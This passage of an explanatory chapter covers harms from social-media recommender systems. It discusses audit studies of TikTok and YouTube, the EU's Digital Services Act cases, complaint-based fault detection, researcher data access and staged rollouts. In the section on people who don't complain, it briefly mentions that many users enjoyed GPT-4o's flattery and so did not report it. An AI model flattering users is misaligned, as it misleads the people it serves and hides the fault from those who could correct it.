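An automated account can show what a system recommends but not what a real person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the effect of recommendations from users' own choices. They gave several accounts the same real user's viewing history. One account then continued with the videos the user had actually watched, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules.

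On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched a smaller amount of partisan material than the real users had. The difference was largest for users who had watched a lot of it. When accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more gradually. These results are good evidence against the idea that YouTube generally pushed people towards political extremes after its changes in 2019. They are much weaker evidence about the worst-affected users, because an average can fall while the system makes things worse for one user in a thousand.

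Exposure also has to affect people before it does harm. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 people, that varied the recommendations on a video site built to resemble YouTube. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' political views. But the experiments were short, and someone's opinion on a policy may be much harder to change than the mood of a teenager who already dislikes her body.

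The evidence from real feeds is more worrying. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths et al., 2024) compared the TikTok feeds of 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The first group's feeds contained 335% more dieting videos and 4,343% more videos that promoted eating disorders, or about 44 times as many. The comparison can't show whether the videos or the illness came first. People with eating disorders may linger on these videos, and TikTok may then show them more. That would still be a feedback loop, but it would not mean that TikTok had caused the illness.

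### Testing how quickly TikTok responds

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran controlled tests of TikTok's main feed, For You, on simulated phones, with five runs for each of three topics. In each run, one account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. A second account skipped everything.

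The researchers then copied the first account by recording the viewing data that the app had sent to TikTok and sending matching data from new accounts. In a check, four copies received about as much cooking content as the original. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". In a final round of 200, half of each group went back to watching the topic and the other half carried on as before. The team counted a *relapse* if an account that had gone back received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin in the other half.

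| Topic | Share for account that skipped everything | Share for account that watched topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38.0% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TikTok responded within a few hundred videos, which a keen user can get through in a day. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo classified the videos from their descriptions, hashtags and creators' profiles. In a comparison with human raters, it recognised only 79% of the cooking videos, so the true share of cooking was probably higher.

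The controls also worked. In a separate test with copies of a cooking account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching every cooking video, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested". The 4.75% was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history. Even for the copies that watched every cooking video, cooking did not dominate the feed, although it would have in the simple model.

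The word "relapse" makes the return of a topic sound more sinister than it was. When the accounts stopped pressing "Not Interested", they also went back to watching every video on the topic, which a recommender could reasonably treat as renewed interest. Kaplan and colleagues did not test a user who tires of pressing the button and returns to skipping. But a person trying to give up betting may well have a weak moment, and in one run out of five, a return to watching brought the videos back even after 200 videos of consistent rejection.

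The test accounts were also far more persistent than most people would be. They rejected every video on the topic, using a button that TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press. This may partly explain why the button worked so much better here than in Mozilla's study of real YouTube users. The accounts also had no other interests that could have replaced the topic in their feeds. Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would get the same results.

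### The European Commission's case against TikTok

According to IT-Online, the European Commission has been investigating TikTok since 19 February 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Two sets of the Commission's preliminary findings concern harm that builds up over time.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission criticised TikTok's "addictive design", including infinite scroll, autoplay and the personalised feed. It said TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It wanted TikTok to introduce effective breaks, phase out features such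 as infinite scroll and adapt the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

TikTok had data on night-time use. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the company's risk assessments with internal documents released in American lawsuits. One internal study found that 19% of users aged 13–15 and 25% of those aged 16–17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. Another document shows that the most active tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spend more than four hours a day on the app. TikTok was therefore already measuring the upper end of the distribution, at least for time spent.

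The same documents show that TikTok's leaders set a guardrail metric for screen-time tools, accepting them only if they reduced time on the app by no more than 5%. For a teenager who spends four hours a day on TikTok, that is at most 12 minutes a day. Many of these documents are undated, and most of those released so far support the plaintiffs' arguments. The companies being sued say they have not yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence.

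#### The rabbit-hole findings

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed the risk of repeatedly recommending similar content nor taken effective measures against it. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

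EU officials told reporters that they had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, they examined some 20,000 videos and consulted psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They also obtained internal TikTok data, but said they did not need the exact algorithm. They concluded that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that selecting "not interested" stopped working after a while.

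Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the button is weak because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. This is hard to reconcile with the cooking test, in which Kaplan and colleagues' accounts watched each video before rejecting it and cooking still almost disappeared. The findings could both be right if the button works only for people who press it every time, or if TikTok treats cooking differently from sadness. Outsiders can't check, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them.

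The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos, rely more on what users say they want, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Ignoring viewing time would probably help people who stare at upsetting videos without wanting more of them, but it would do less for a girl who likes and saves the dieting videos that are making her ill.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control", according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). The findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Officials acknowledged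 that other platforms also lead users into rabbit holes and said they were looking beyond TikTok.

### What TikTok says about repetition

TikTok had already acknowledged the problem in its 2025 risk report, which the Digital Services Act required it to publish. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for a narrow range of videos that may affect well-being when someone sees them repeatedly, even if each one follows the rules. TikTok recognises in the report that recommendations based on past engagement can produce a feed of such videos.

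TikTok rates this risk as part of "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also covers overuse, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the category's severity as medium-high and harm as likely, and concludes that its safeguards reduce the overall risk from medium-high to medium. Readers can't tell from a single rating whether the risk from repetition fell, stayed the same or rose while another risk fell.

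TikTok's main safeguard is a set of *dispersion models*, which are meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. According to Chapman and Steinberg, the themes include "mental health narratives" and extreme dieting and fitness content that doesn't quite break the rules. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it allows. Isola quotes only TikTok's statement that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

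That missing number matters a great deal. A rule against two videos in a row on the same theme would still let one theme fill half the feed. A limit of one video in five would hold the theme in the earlier example at 20% from the 14th refresh on, but someone who watches 500 videos a day could still see 100 on that theme. An operator that wants to prevent cumulative harm may therefore need to limit the total number of videos on a theme as well as their spacing.

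#### Why removal counts cannot show whether dispersion works

TikTok supports its medium rating by citing the number of videos it removed. From the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, it removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges after users reported them, according to Chapman and Steinberg.

Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos that TikTok has no reason to remove. The removal count would be the same whether a user saw one permitted video about loneliness or a hundred.

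TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords as of March 2025. This figure measures use of the tool, but not how people's feeds changed afterwards. Comparing a theme's share of users' feeds before and after they set a filter would show that, especially if similar users who set no filter were included. For dispersion, TikTok could publish how many users exceed a given theme share with the dispersion models on and with them off.

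#### The users TikTok left unprotected

TikTok has already run an experiment that could provide this comparison. In December 2021 it announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos. Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026) reports, citing a Bloomberg investigation, that TikTok withheld the change from a control group of 10% of its American users. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* puts the group at about 15 million people and adds that TikTok wanted to measure the effect on engagement. TikTok responded that it was committed to user safety.

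The control group included minors, one of whom was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal cite TikTok's internal review of the 7,563 videos he viewed in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. Themes such as sadness or personal struggles appeared in 73% of them, and nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules. Even if every video that broke the rules had one of those themes, about 63% of the videos he watched had those themes and broke no rules, so removing every violation would have left most of the videos with those themes in place.

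The experiment as a whole could show whether dispersion reduced exposure, although one person's history can't show what the protection would have changed or what caused his death. Even a pattern that affected one user in 10,000 would appear in about 1,500 of the 15 million people in the control group, and TikTok could compare that rate with the rate among protected users. The senators asked for the complete results by 1 September 2026, including any differences between the groups.

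## Detection by users, researchers and regulators

The people in TikTok's control group had no way of knowing that their feeds lacked a safeguard, so they could not complain about it. But when users can see a fault, they often notice it before the operator does, or at least before the operator admits it.

### Turning complaints into a signal

Most complaints to a large service have nothing to do with a new fault. To find the ones that do, the operator first groups complaints by subject. The category a user picks from a menu, such as "violence", is too broad, so software also analyses the text of each complaint and records which item and which part of the app it concerns. "Why is my feed full of fights?" and "I just saw a man get shot" belong in the same group, although they have no words in common.

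The operator then compares the number of complaints in each group with that group's normal rate. Suppose a service usually gets 20,000 complaints an hour, 40 of them about violence in short videos. One evening, it gets 90 about such violence in one hour. Nobody would notice the extra 50 in the total, because they are only about a third of its standard deviation (the square root of 20,000, or 141). But they are about eight times the group's usual standard deviation of 6.3.

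The square-root rule assumes that people complain independently, but they often don't. An influencer who tells followers to report a rival can produce thousands of complaints in an hour. Operators therefore do better to count the users who complain rather than the reports they send, and to base the normal range on past data for the same hour of the week.

The last step is to match the group to recent changes. If the logs record which version of the software served each user, the operator can look for versions whose users complain unusually often. For example, if a new ranking model serves 5% of users and they send 60% of the complaints about violence, they are complaining at about 28 times the rate of everyone else. If the operator had given the model to all users at once, it could only compare when the complaints rose with when each change was made, which would do little to identify the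 cause on a day with fifty changes. Anthropic at first missed a match of this kind in August 2025.

#### People who don't complain

The number of complaints depends on more than the number of people harmed:

complaints = people affected × share who notice × share of those who report it

Suppose a fault shows killings to 100,000 people. If 80% of them realise something is wrong and 1% of those report it, the operator gets 800 complaints. Now suppose another fault hides job adverts from 100,000 people. If 0.1% of them find out and 1% of those report it, the operator gets one complaint.

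People may also fail to report harmful behaviour because they enjoy it, as many users enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery. Children may not know how to report a problem, or may fear losing their phones if they do. If adults are ten times as likely as children to complain, a fault that affects both equally will seem to affect mainly adults.

A confusing reporting tool makes a service look safer because fewer users report problems. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content did not meet EU rules, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

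An operator can compensate for low reporting by asking a random sample of users whether anything in their feed upset them that week. Such a survey doesn't detect harm that users cannot see. To detect that harm, someone has to compare what different users receive.

### Violent videos on Instagram Reels

In late February 2025, Instagram users began to report that Reels, the app's short-video feed, was showing them one video after another of beatings and killings. Duffy reported in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* that Instagram had already labelled many of the videos "sensitive content". According to heise's *Meta intervenes after flood of violent videos on Instagram*, one user described six violent videos in a row, and some people saw such videos despite choosing the strictest setting for sensitive material. The accounts that posted them had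 names such as "PeopleDyingHub", and some of the videos had millions of views (PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025)).

Someone who saw this only in their own feed might have wondered what they had done to cause it. Public posts on other social networks let users discover that others were seeing it too, much as an operator's software groups similar cases.

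Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error that caused some users to see Reels content "that should not have been recommended". It did not disclose the cause or the number of people affected, according to BOOM's *Meta Fixes Error That Pushed Graphic Videos Into Instagram Feeds*. It does not appear to have said since then how long the error lasted, or whether its own monitoring detected the error before users complained.

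The wording suggests that the failure was in the rules that keep certain videos out of recommendations, not in the rules for deleting them. Meta allows some graphic videos, for example if they raise awareness of human rights abuses. If many of the recommended videos were of this kind, they would not count towards Meta's published prevalence figure, which covers only violations. Even a large one-day rise in violations would barely change the figure. If an error raised violent content from 0.06% of views to 0.60% for one day, the average for a 90-day quarter would rise only to 0.066%.

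Complaints worked here because the fault was sudden and horrifying. They worked less well against the violent content that remained after the fix, because people who seek it out have little reason to report it. CBS News identified more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted real violence as short meme videos between February and April 2025. It found that gambling sites, crypto apps and other advertisers banned by Meta were paying such pages to insert promotions among the violent videos.

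### Testing a feed from outside

Researchers can study what a feed does without relying on complaints by simulating users, using real users' data, or changing what real users see.

#### Automated test accounts

A *sock puppet* is an automated account like those in the earlier tests of YouTube and TikTok. It follows a fixed rule, such as watching every video about an election and swiping past the rest. Software records each post the platform sends, and researchers compare the record with another account's or with other data. Because they control everything the account does, they know its feed is not a response to some forgotten search or a friend's taste.

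Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, used sock-puppet accounts to check the data that platforms give researchers. One account used TikTok's For You feed from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election, and the other used Instagram's Explore feed for seven weeks before and after the German election of February 2025. In more than 200 hours of swiping, they collected over 4,000 posts. They then looked for the same posts in the companies' research APIs, which let approved researchers query public posts.

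The researchers found about 75% of the TikTok posts but only about half of the Instagram ones. Much of the information accompanying those posts was also missing. Instagram sent the browser 236 pieces of data with a single post, but Meta's API offered researchers 100 of them, and its simpler web page offered 14.

One of Meta's filters excludes accounts with too few followers, so the gaps are not random. A researcher using the official tool could miss a new account that posts gore, even while Instagram is recommending that account to strangers.

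Results from two accounts used mostly to watch political content can't show how complete the data would be for dieting or gambling, and some of the missing posts may have disappeared from the platforms before the researchers looked them up. Both companies have also changed what they count as public several times since. Sock puppets are a poor way to measure how common a problem is. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one user in 1,000 requires about 3,000 independent accounts that resemble real users. Sock puppets also can't measure harms to the people using a system, such as depression or financial loss.

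#### Donated feeds

In *data donation*, volunteers give researchers a record of what a platform showed them. They can download their history from the platform or install a browser extension that saves posts as they appear. The researchers remove identifying details, label the posts and compare users.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, combined data donation with an experiment in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished.

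Volunteers also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts each feed would show them, then uploaded the file. There were 784 volunteers at the start and 599 at the end, about one participant in eight each time. Each person donated both feeds, so differences between people's tastes could not explain differences between the feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feeds and 11.3% of the algorithmic ones. Posts from political activists made up 21.5% of the chronological feeds and 27.3% of the algorithmic ones. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feeds, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher.

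The table shows how switching feeds changed people's views in the experiment, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switched to algorithmic feed | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
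| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people who start using the algorithmic feed follow new accounts that it recommends, then keep following them after they switch it off. This could explain why a large study on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from removing the algorithm. Similarly, operators who remove a feature from long-standing users may learn nothing about what it did to them when they first got it.

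The difference between the columns may have another cause. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed. They had to choose it deliberately, so they may react differently to recommendations in ways the survey didn't measure. Compliance was self-reported for most participants. The results describe X in 2023, under its owner at the time, and the algorithm may have changed even during the study. Switching feeds in either direction had no detectable effect on well-being or on hostility between the parties.

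Donated data is also limited by who volunteers. People who install research software on a desktop computer are probably not typical users, and people who have something to hide or are in serious distress may be the least likely to take part.

#### Reordering a real feed

A browser extension can also change a feed before the user sees it. This lets outsiders run something close to a company's own A/B test without its permission.

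*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to rerank feeds on X. It ran for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. When a participant opened the For You feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The server marked posts with at least four of them as hostile, rearranged the feed and sent it back. This took about three seconds, and the control groups had the same delay.

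The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven days, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one treatment group, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91% relative to its control group. It added hostile posts from other participants' feeds for another treatment group, which saw 23% more of them than its own control group.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 points warmer (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). In short surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported about five points less anger and the second about five points more, but the effect on emotions had gone by the final survey. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed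 the extension affecting their experience.

Both confidence intervals barely exclude zero, but the opposite results in two separate experiments make the finding more convincing. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect to about three years of change in American partisan hostility, which makes two points on a hundred-point scale sound dramatic. Nobody measured whether the effect lasted beyond the following day. The study covered only desktop browsers and people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts.

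The extension study's result is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's algorithm had no detectable effect on hostility between parties, because they compared two complete feeds, while the extension changed one ingredient of the feed much more sharply. An extension can show how a different ranking would affect people, but it works only with the posts it can collect, so it can't show what the platform considered and rejected. It also can't change the feed in a phone app, where many people do most of their scrolling.

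### What EU law requires

These studies involved thousands of people at most. Finding out how many of a billion users saw something requires the operator's records, and the EU's Digital Services Act is the most ambitious attempt to give outsiders access to them. It places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox to the services subject to these duties, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the law has no category for large AI services (Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

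*Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the main duties. Under Article 34, a company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The risks include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights or elections, and serious harm to minors or to people's physical and mental health. The company must consider how its recommender and advertising systems contribute, and must keep the supporting documents for three years. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include testing and changing the recommender.

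This covers most of the harms described so far, including those from permitted videos. However, the law doesn't tell companies what to measure, so TikTok could rely on removal counts when it assessed the risk from repetitive content.

The Commission and national regulators published the first annual overview of these risks in November 2025. It gives job adverts that reach men and women unequally as an example of discrimination, and notes that Microsoft recorded a similar risk in its 2024 assessment of its search engine, Bing. But this overview, too, summarises what companies and campaign groups reported, and does not measure how many people the problem affected.

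#### Yearly audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If any opinion is other than positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead. Article 42 requires the company to publish the risk assessment, the audit report and its response.

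Readers can easily mistake a positive audit opinion for a finding that the service is safe. An auditor may conclude, without sampling any feeds, that a company carried out a diligent assessment with the right people and documents. EY's 2022 check of Meta's prevalence figures had a similar gap because it did not cover the accuracy of the labels. A more useful audit would rerun a sample of the company's measurements or send test items through the live safeguards.

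Companies have up to three months after receiving an audit report to publish it with the assessment. The first group of platforms had to complete their assessments by August 2023, but the reports came out in November 2024. By then, models that retrain every hour had changed thousands of times. Audits can help improve a company's procedures, but they are far too slow to detect an incident like the one on Reels.

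#### Researchers' access to data

Under Article 40, researchers apply directly to a platform for public posts and to a national regulator for data that the platform does not publish. The regulator decides whether to grant them the status of *vetted researcher* and request the data on their behalf. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, the unpublished data can include internal documents and the histories of what a platform recommended to individual users. A researcher would need those histories to measure cumulative exposure without creating accounts or recruiting volunteers.

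The route to public data has existed for longer but has worked poorly. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok may have made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025) reported that this could hamper research into whether users, including children, see harmful content. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers enough access.

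Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since late October 2025. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and show that they need everything they ask for. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, and they must publish the results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, because so many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

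Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe what happened when their team applied for data to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and asked for posts that TikTok's research API had failed to supply, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

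The researchers applied for the data through the Dutch regulator, but the decision was up to the Irish regulator, which refused on 19 February 2026 because the application failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers worked full time at two Dutch universities, but they had not proved that they belonged to a research organisation because their documents were not in an official language of Ireland. The Irish regulator also wanted more detail on security, independence from commercial interests, and why they needed the data.

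Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame for their failed application. They treated it like a bid for a research grant, and now think of it as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also applied before the regulators had issued much of their guidance. But both had studied Article 40 closely, and two members of the team had taken part in a pilot scheme for it. Since their application still failed on five conditions, a small research group with no legal department has little chance of succeeding.

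Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said that nobody had yet obtained any data nearly seven months after the system opened, but that the process was improving as guidance developed (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

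### The dispute over access

Companies have real reasons to be cautious about sharing data. A list of someone's recommended videos can reveal an illness, a sexual orientation or a crisis. Lax sharing by Facebook let the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtain data on up to 87 million users through an academic's quiz app. Details of a ranking system could also help spammers or competitors. The law lets a platform ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the Irish regulator can also end a researcher's access if the conditions are no longer met.

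Researchers reply that without the data, outsiders have to take companies' word that their safeguards work. They suspect that some objections are excuses. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data", and argues that companies exploit this by offering only anonymous, aggregated figures they chose in advance. WIRED's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* reports that misinformation researchers have also described obstruction and court battles over data they are legally entitled to.

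The privacy argument is strong for individual histories, which Goanta and Iamnitchi agree need strict safeguards, but weak for many of the most useful figures. Meta could say how many people saw the violent Reels, and TikTok could say how many teenagers get more than 30% of their videos on one sad theme, without revealing anything about any individual. Researchers would need more than totals to check how a company calculated them, but a few vetted people could examine a sample of records on the company's own secure computers.

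*The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by the Republican majority of the US House Judiciary Committee, argues that the European Commission has gained enough control over online speech to suppress views that threaten its power. A duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" does leave regulators room to favour some opinions over others. This objection is much weaker against data access, which doesn't require a platform to remove or demote anything. Outside researchers could use the data to check whether regulators were pushing platforms to suppress lawful speech.

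### Britain and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act also requires risk assessments, and it allows the regulator, Ofcom, to demand information from companies. Researchers have had less help getting data. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. A 2025 law lets ministers create a right of access for researchers, but an expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

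The United States has no general federal right of access for researchers. Much of what outsiders know about companies' internal measurements comes from lawsuits, which can force the release of documents that companies would not otherwise publish. But lawyers choose these documents to win a case, and the documents usually become public years after the events.

Settlements can impose new safeguards without giving outsiders a way to test them. Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states, which still needed court approval in September, includes default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for teenagers. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. She has a stake in the answer as lead author of the British taskforce's report. However, Meta's earlier settlement over housing adverts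 supports her concern, because the public results seem to have stopped long before court oversight was due to end.

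## Correcting a system while it runs

Only the operator can correct a fault, no matter who discovers it, and the operator usually has to act before it knows the cause. Suppose engineers learn that a new ranking model is filling some people's feeds with videos of fights. They first limit exposure by making sure nobody else gets the model. Then they restore acceptable behaviour for people who already have it by returning them to the old model or a simpler feed. They look for the cause only after that. Once they have fixed it, they repair the data that the fault distorted and work out whom it affected.

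Looking for the cause before stopping the fault would leave people exposed to it, and the search can take months. Facebook's engineers took about five months to find the cause of the ranking failure of 2021–22. According to a teaching case from SREcon (2021), a conference for engineers who keep online services running, machine learning failures often involve more parts of an organisation, and a wider variety of them, than other failures do. The engineer in the case has to question customer support, the finance department and retail managers as well as the people who built the model. Before switching anything off, engineers should save the faulty model and its logs, because they may be unable to reproduce the fault afterwards.

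### Staged rollout

An operator can limit the exposure in advance with a *staged rollout*, which releases a change to a small share of users and then to larger shares if no fault appears. Suppose a service with 1 billion daily users gives a new model to 1% of them on the first day and 10% on the second. A fault that engineers catch after 36 hours has reached at most 100 million people instead of a billion. Most of them have also had it for only half a day:

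10 million × 1 day + 100 million × ½ day = 60 million user-days

An immediate full release would have caused 1.5 billion user-days of exposure, 25 times as much as the staged release. The fault is limited to 100 million users only if the 10% group includes the original 1%. If the operator draws a new group for the second day, the fault can reach 110 million.

Releasing a correction to 10% of a billion users first would still expose a hundred million people to any harm it causes. Starting with 0.01% would limit the first day's exposure to 100,000 people, but a harm that affects one user in a million would have only about a one-in-ten chance of occurring among them.

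In a staged rollout, as in an A/B test, some users have the new version and others don't. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) explains how the two differ. An A/B test measures whether a feature is successful, and its result comes on a fixed date. A staged rollout checks whether the feature is breaking something, so it monitors the core of the service and uses a statistical test that allows repeated looks at the data.

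### Automatic stop rules

Every change to Meta's code or settings has to pass an automatic system called the Service Health Checker, described in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026). At each stage of a rollout, the checker fetches measurements, such as the error rate, from the servers that have received the change. It can compare them with a fixed limit or with the same measurements from servers that still run the old version. The second comparison is usually more useful because evening peaks and weekends affect both groups of servers equally. If a check fails, most of Meta's release systems return to the previous version automatically, while some pause and call the engineer on duty.

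Netflix has used a test that monitors a software release continuously and can stop it automatically, while keeping the rate of false alarms below a set limit. The betting test described earlier gives the same kind of guarantee. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that the Netflix test caught bugs and slowdowns before they reached the full service.

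KL and colleagues consider false alarms the main drawback of running these checks. Each one delays a release and any others waiting behind it, and engineers soon ignore or delete a check that keeps failing for no reason. Even a low error rate adds up over many checks. If a rollout has three stages with 20 independent checks at each, and every check has a 1% chance of failing by accident, the chance that a false alarm stops a harmless rollout is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. With a 0.1% chance per check, it is 6%. Some of the delayed releases will be safety fixes, so a false alarm can also prolong the harm they were meant to stop.

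Meta cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. One improvement let engineers test a proposed check on 30 days of past data to see which real incidents it would have caught and how often it would have failed needlessly. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures and found nearly the same false-positive rate as Meta's own records. However, Meta labels its alarms partly by whether engineers tried the same change again after a rollback. If the second attempt goes smoothly, the alarm may look like a mistake, even if the change does harm that takes weeks to appear.

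How many false stops to accept depends on how much damage a missed fault would do. If releasing a faulty version does 50 times as much damage as a needless delay, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds about 2%. The rule would still be a good one even if nearly all such stops were false. Meta is extending its checker to report how badly and how widely a check failed, so that release systems can react more strongly to serious failures.

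#### Why slow harms pass every stage

Meta gives each new service a default set of checks on processor use, memory, crashes and errors. Most teams never changed the defaults, so these became the most common checks in the company. They detect broken software but not a feed full of fights, which uses no more memory than any other feed.

Even a well-chosen check needs time. KL and colleagues describe "slow burns", faults that become visible only after hours of traffic, and explain that a rollout can't wait indefinitely because other changes are queuing behind it. Many harms to users take much longer to appear. If an effect takes a month to reach half its final size, as in the earlier example, only about 2.3% of the full effect appears during a one-day stage. Detecting an effect that small takes about 1,900 times as many users as detecting the full one. Adding more one-day stages hardly helps,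 because each group of users has had the change for only a few days when the rollout ends. To catch such a harm, the operator needs a long holdout and a way to reverse the change once the result is known.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores the old software, but the logs still contain behaviour that the fault produced. In the fight-video example, some people watched the fights that appeared in their feeds, so the logs record them as interested in fights. The old model learns from those logs at its next update and keeps recommending fights, even though its code is sound. The 60 million user-days in the rollout example are only 0.2% of a month's data, but if the fault promoted a newly uploaded video, they may include almost all the data the system has on who likes that video.

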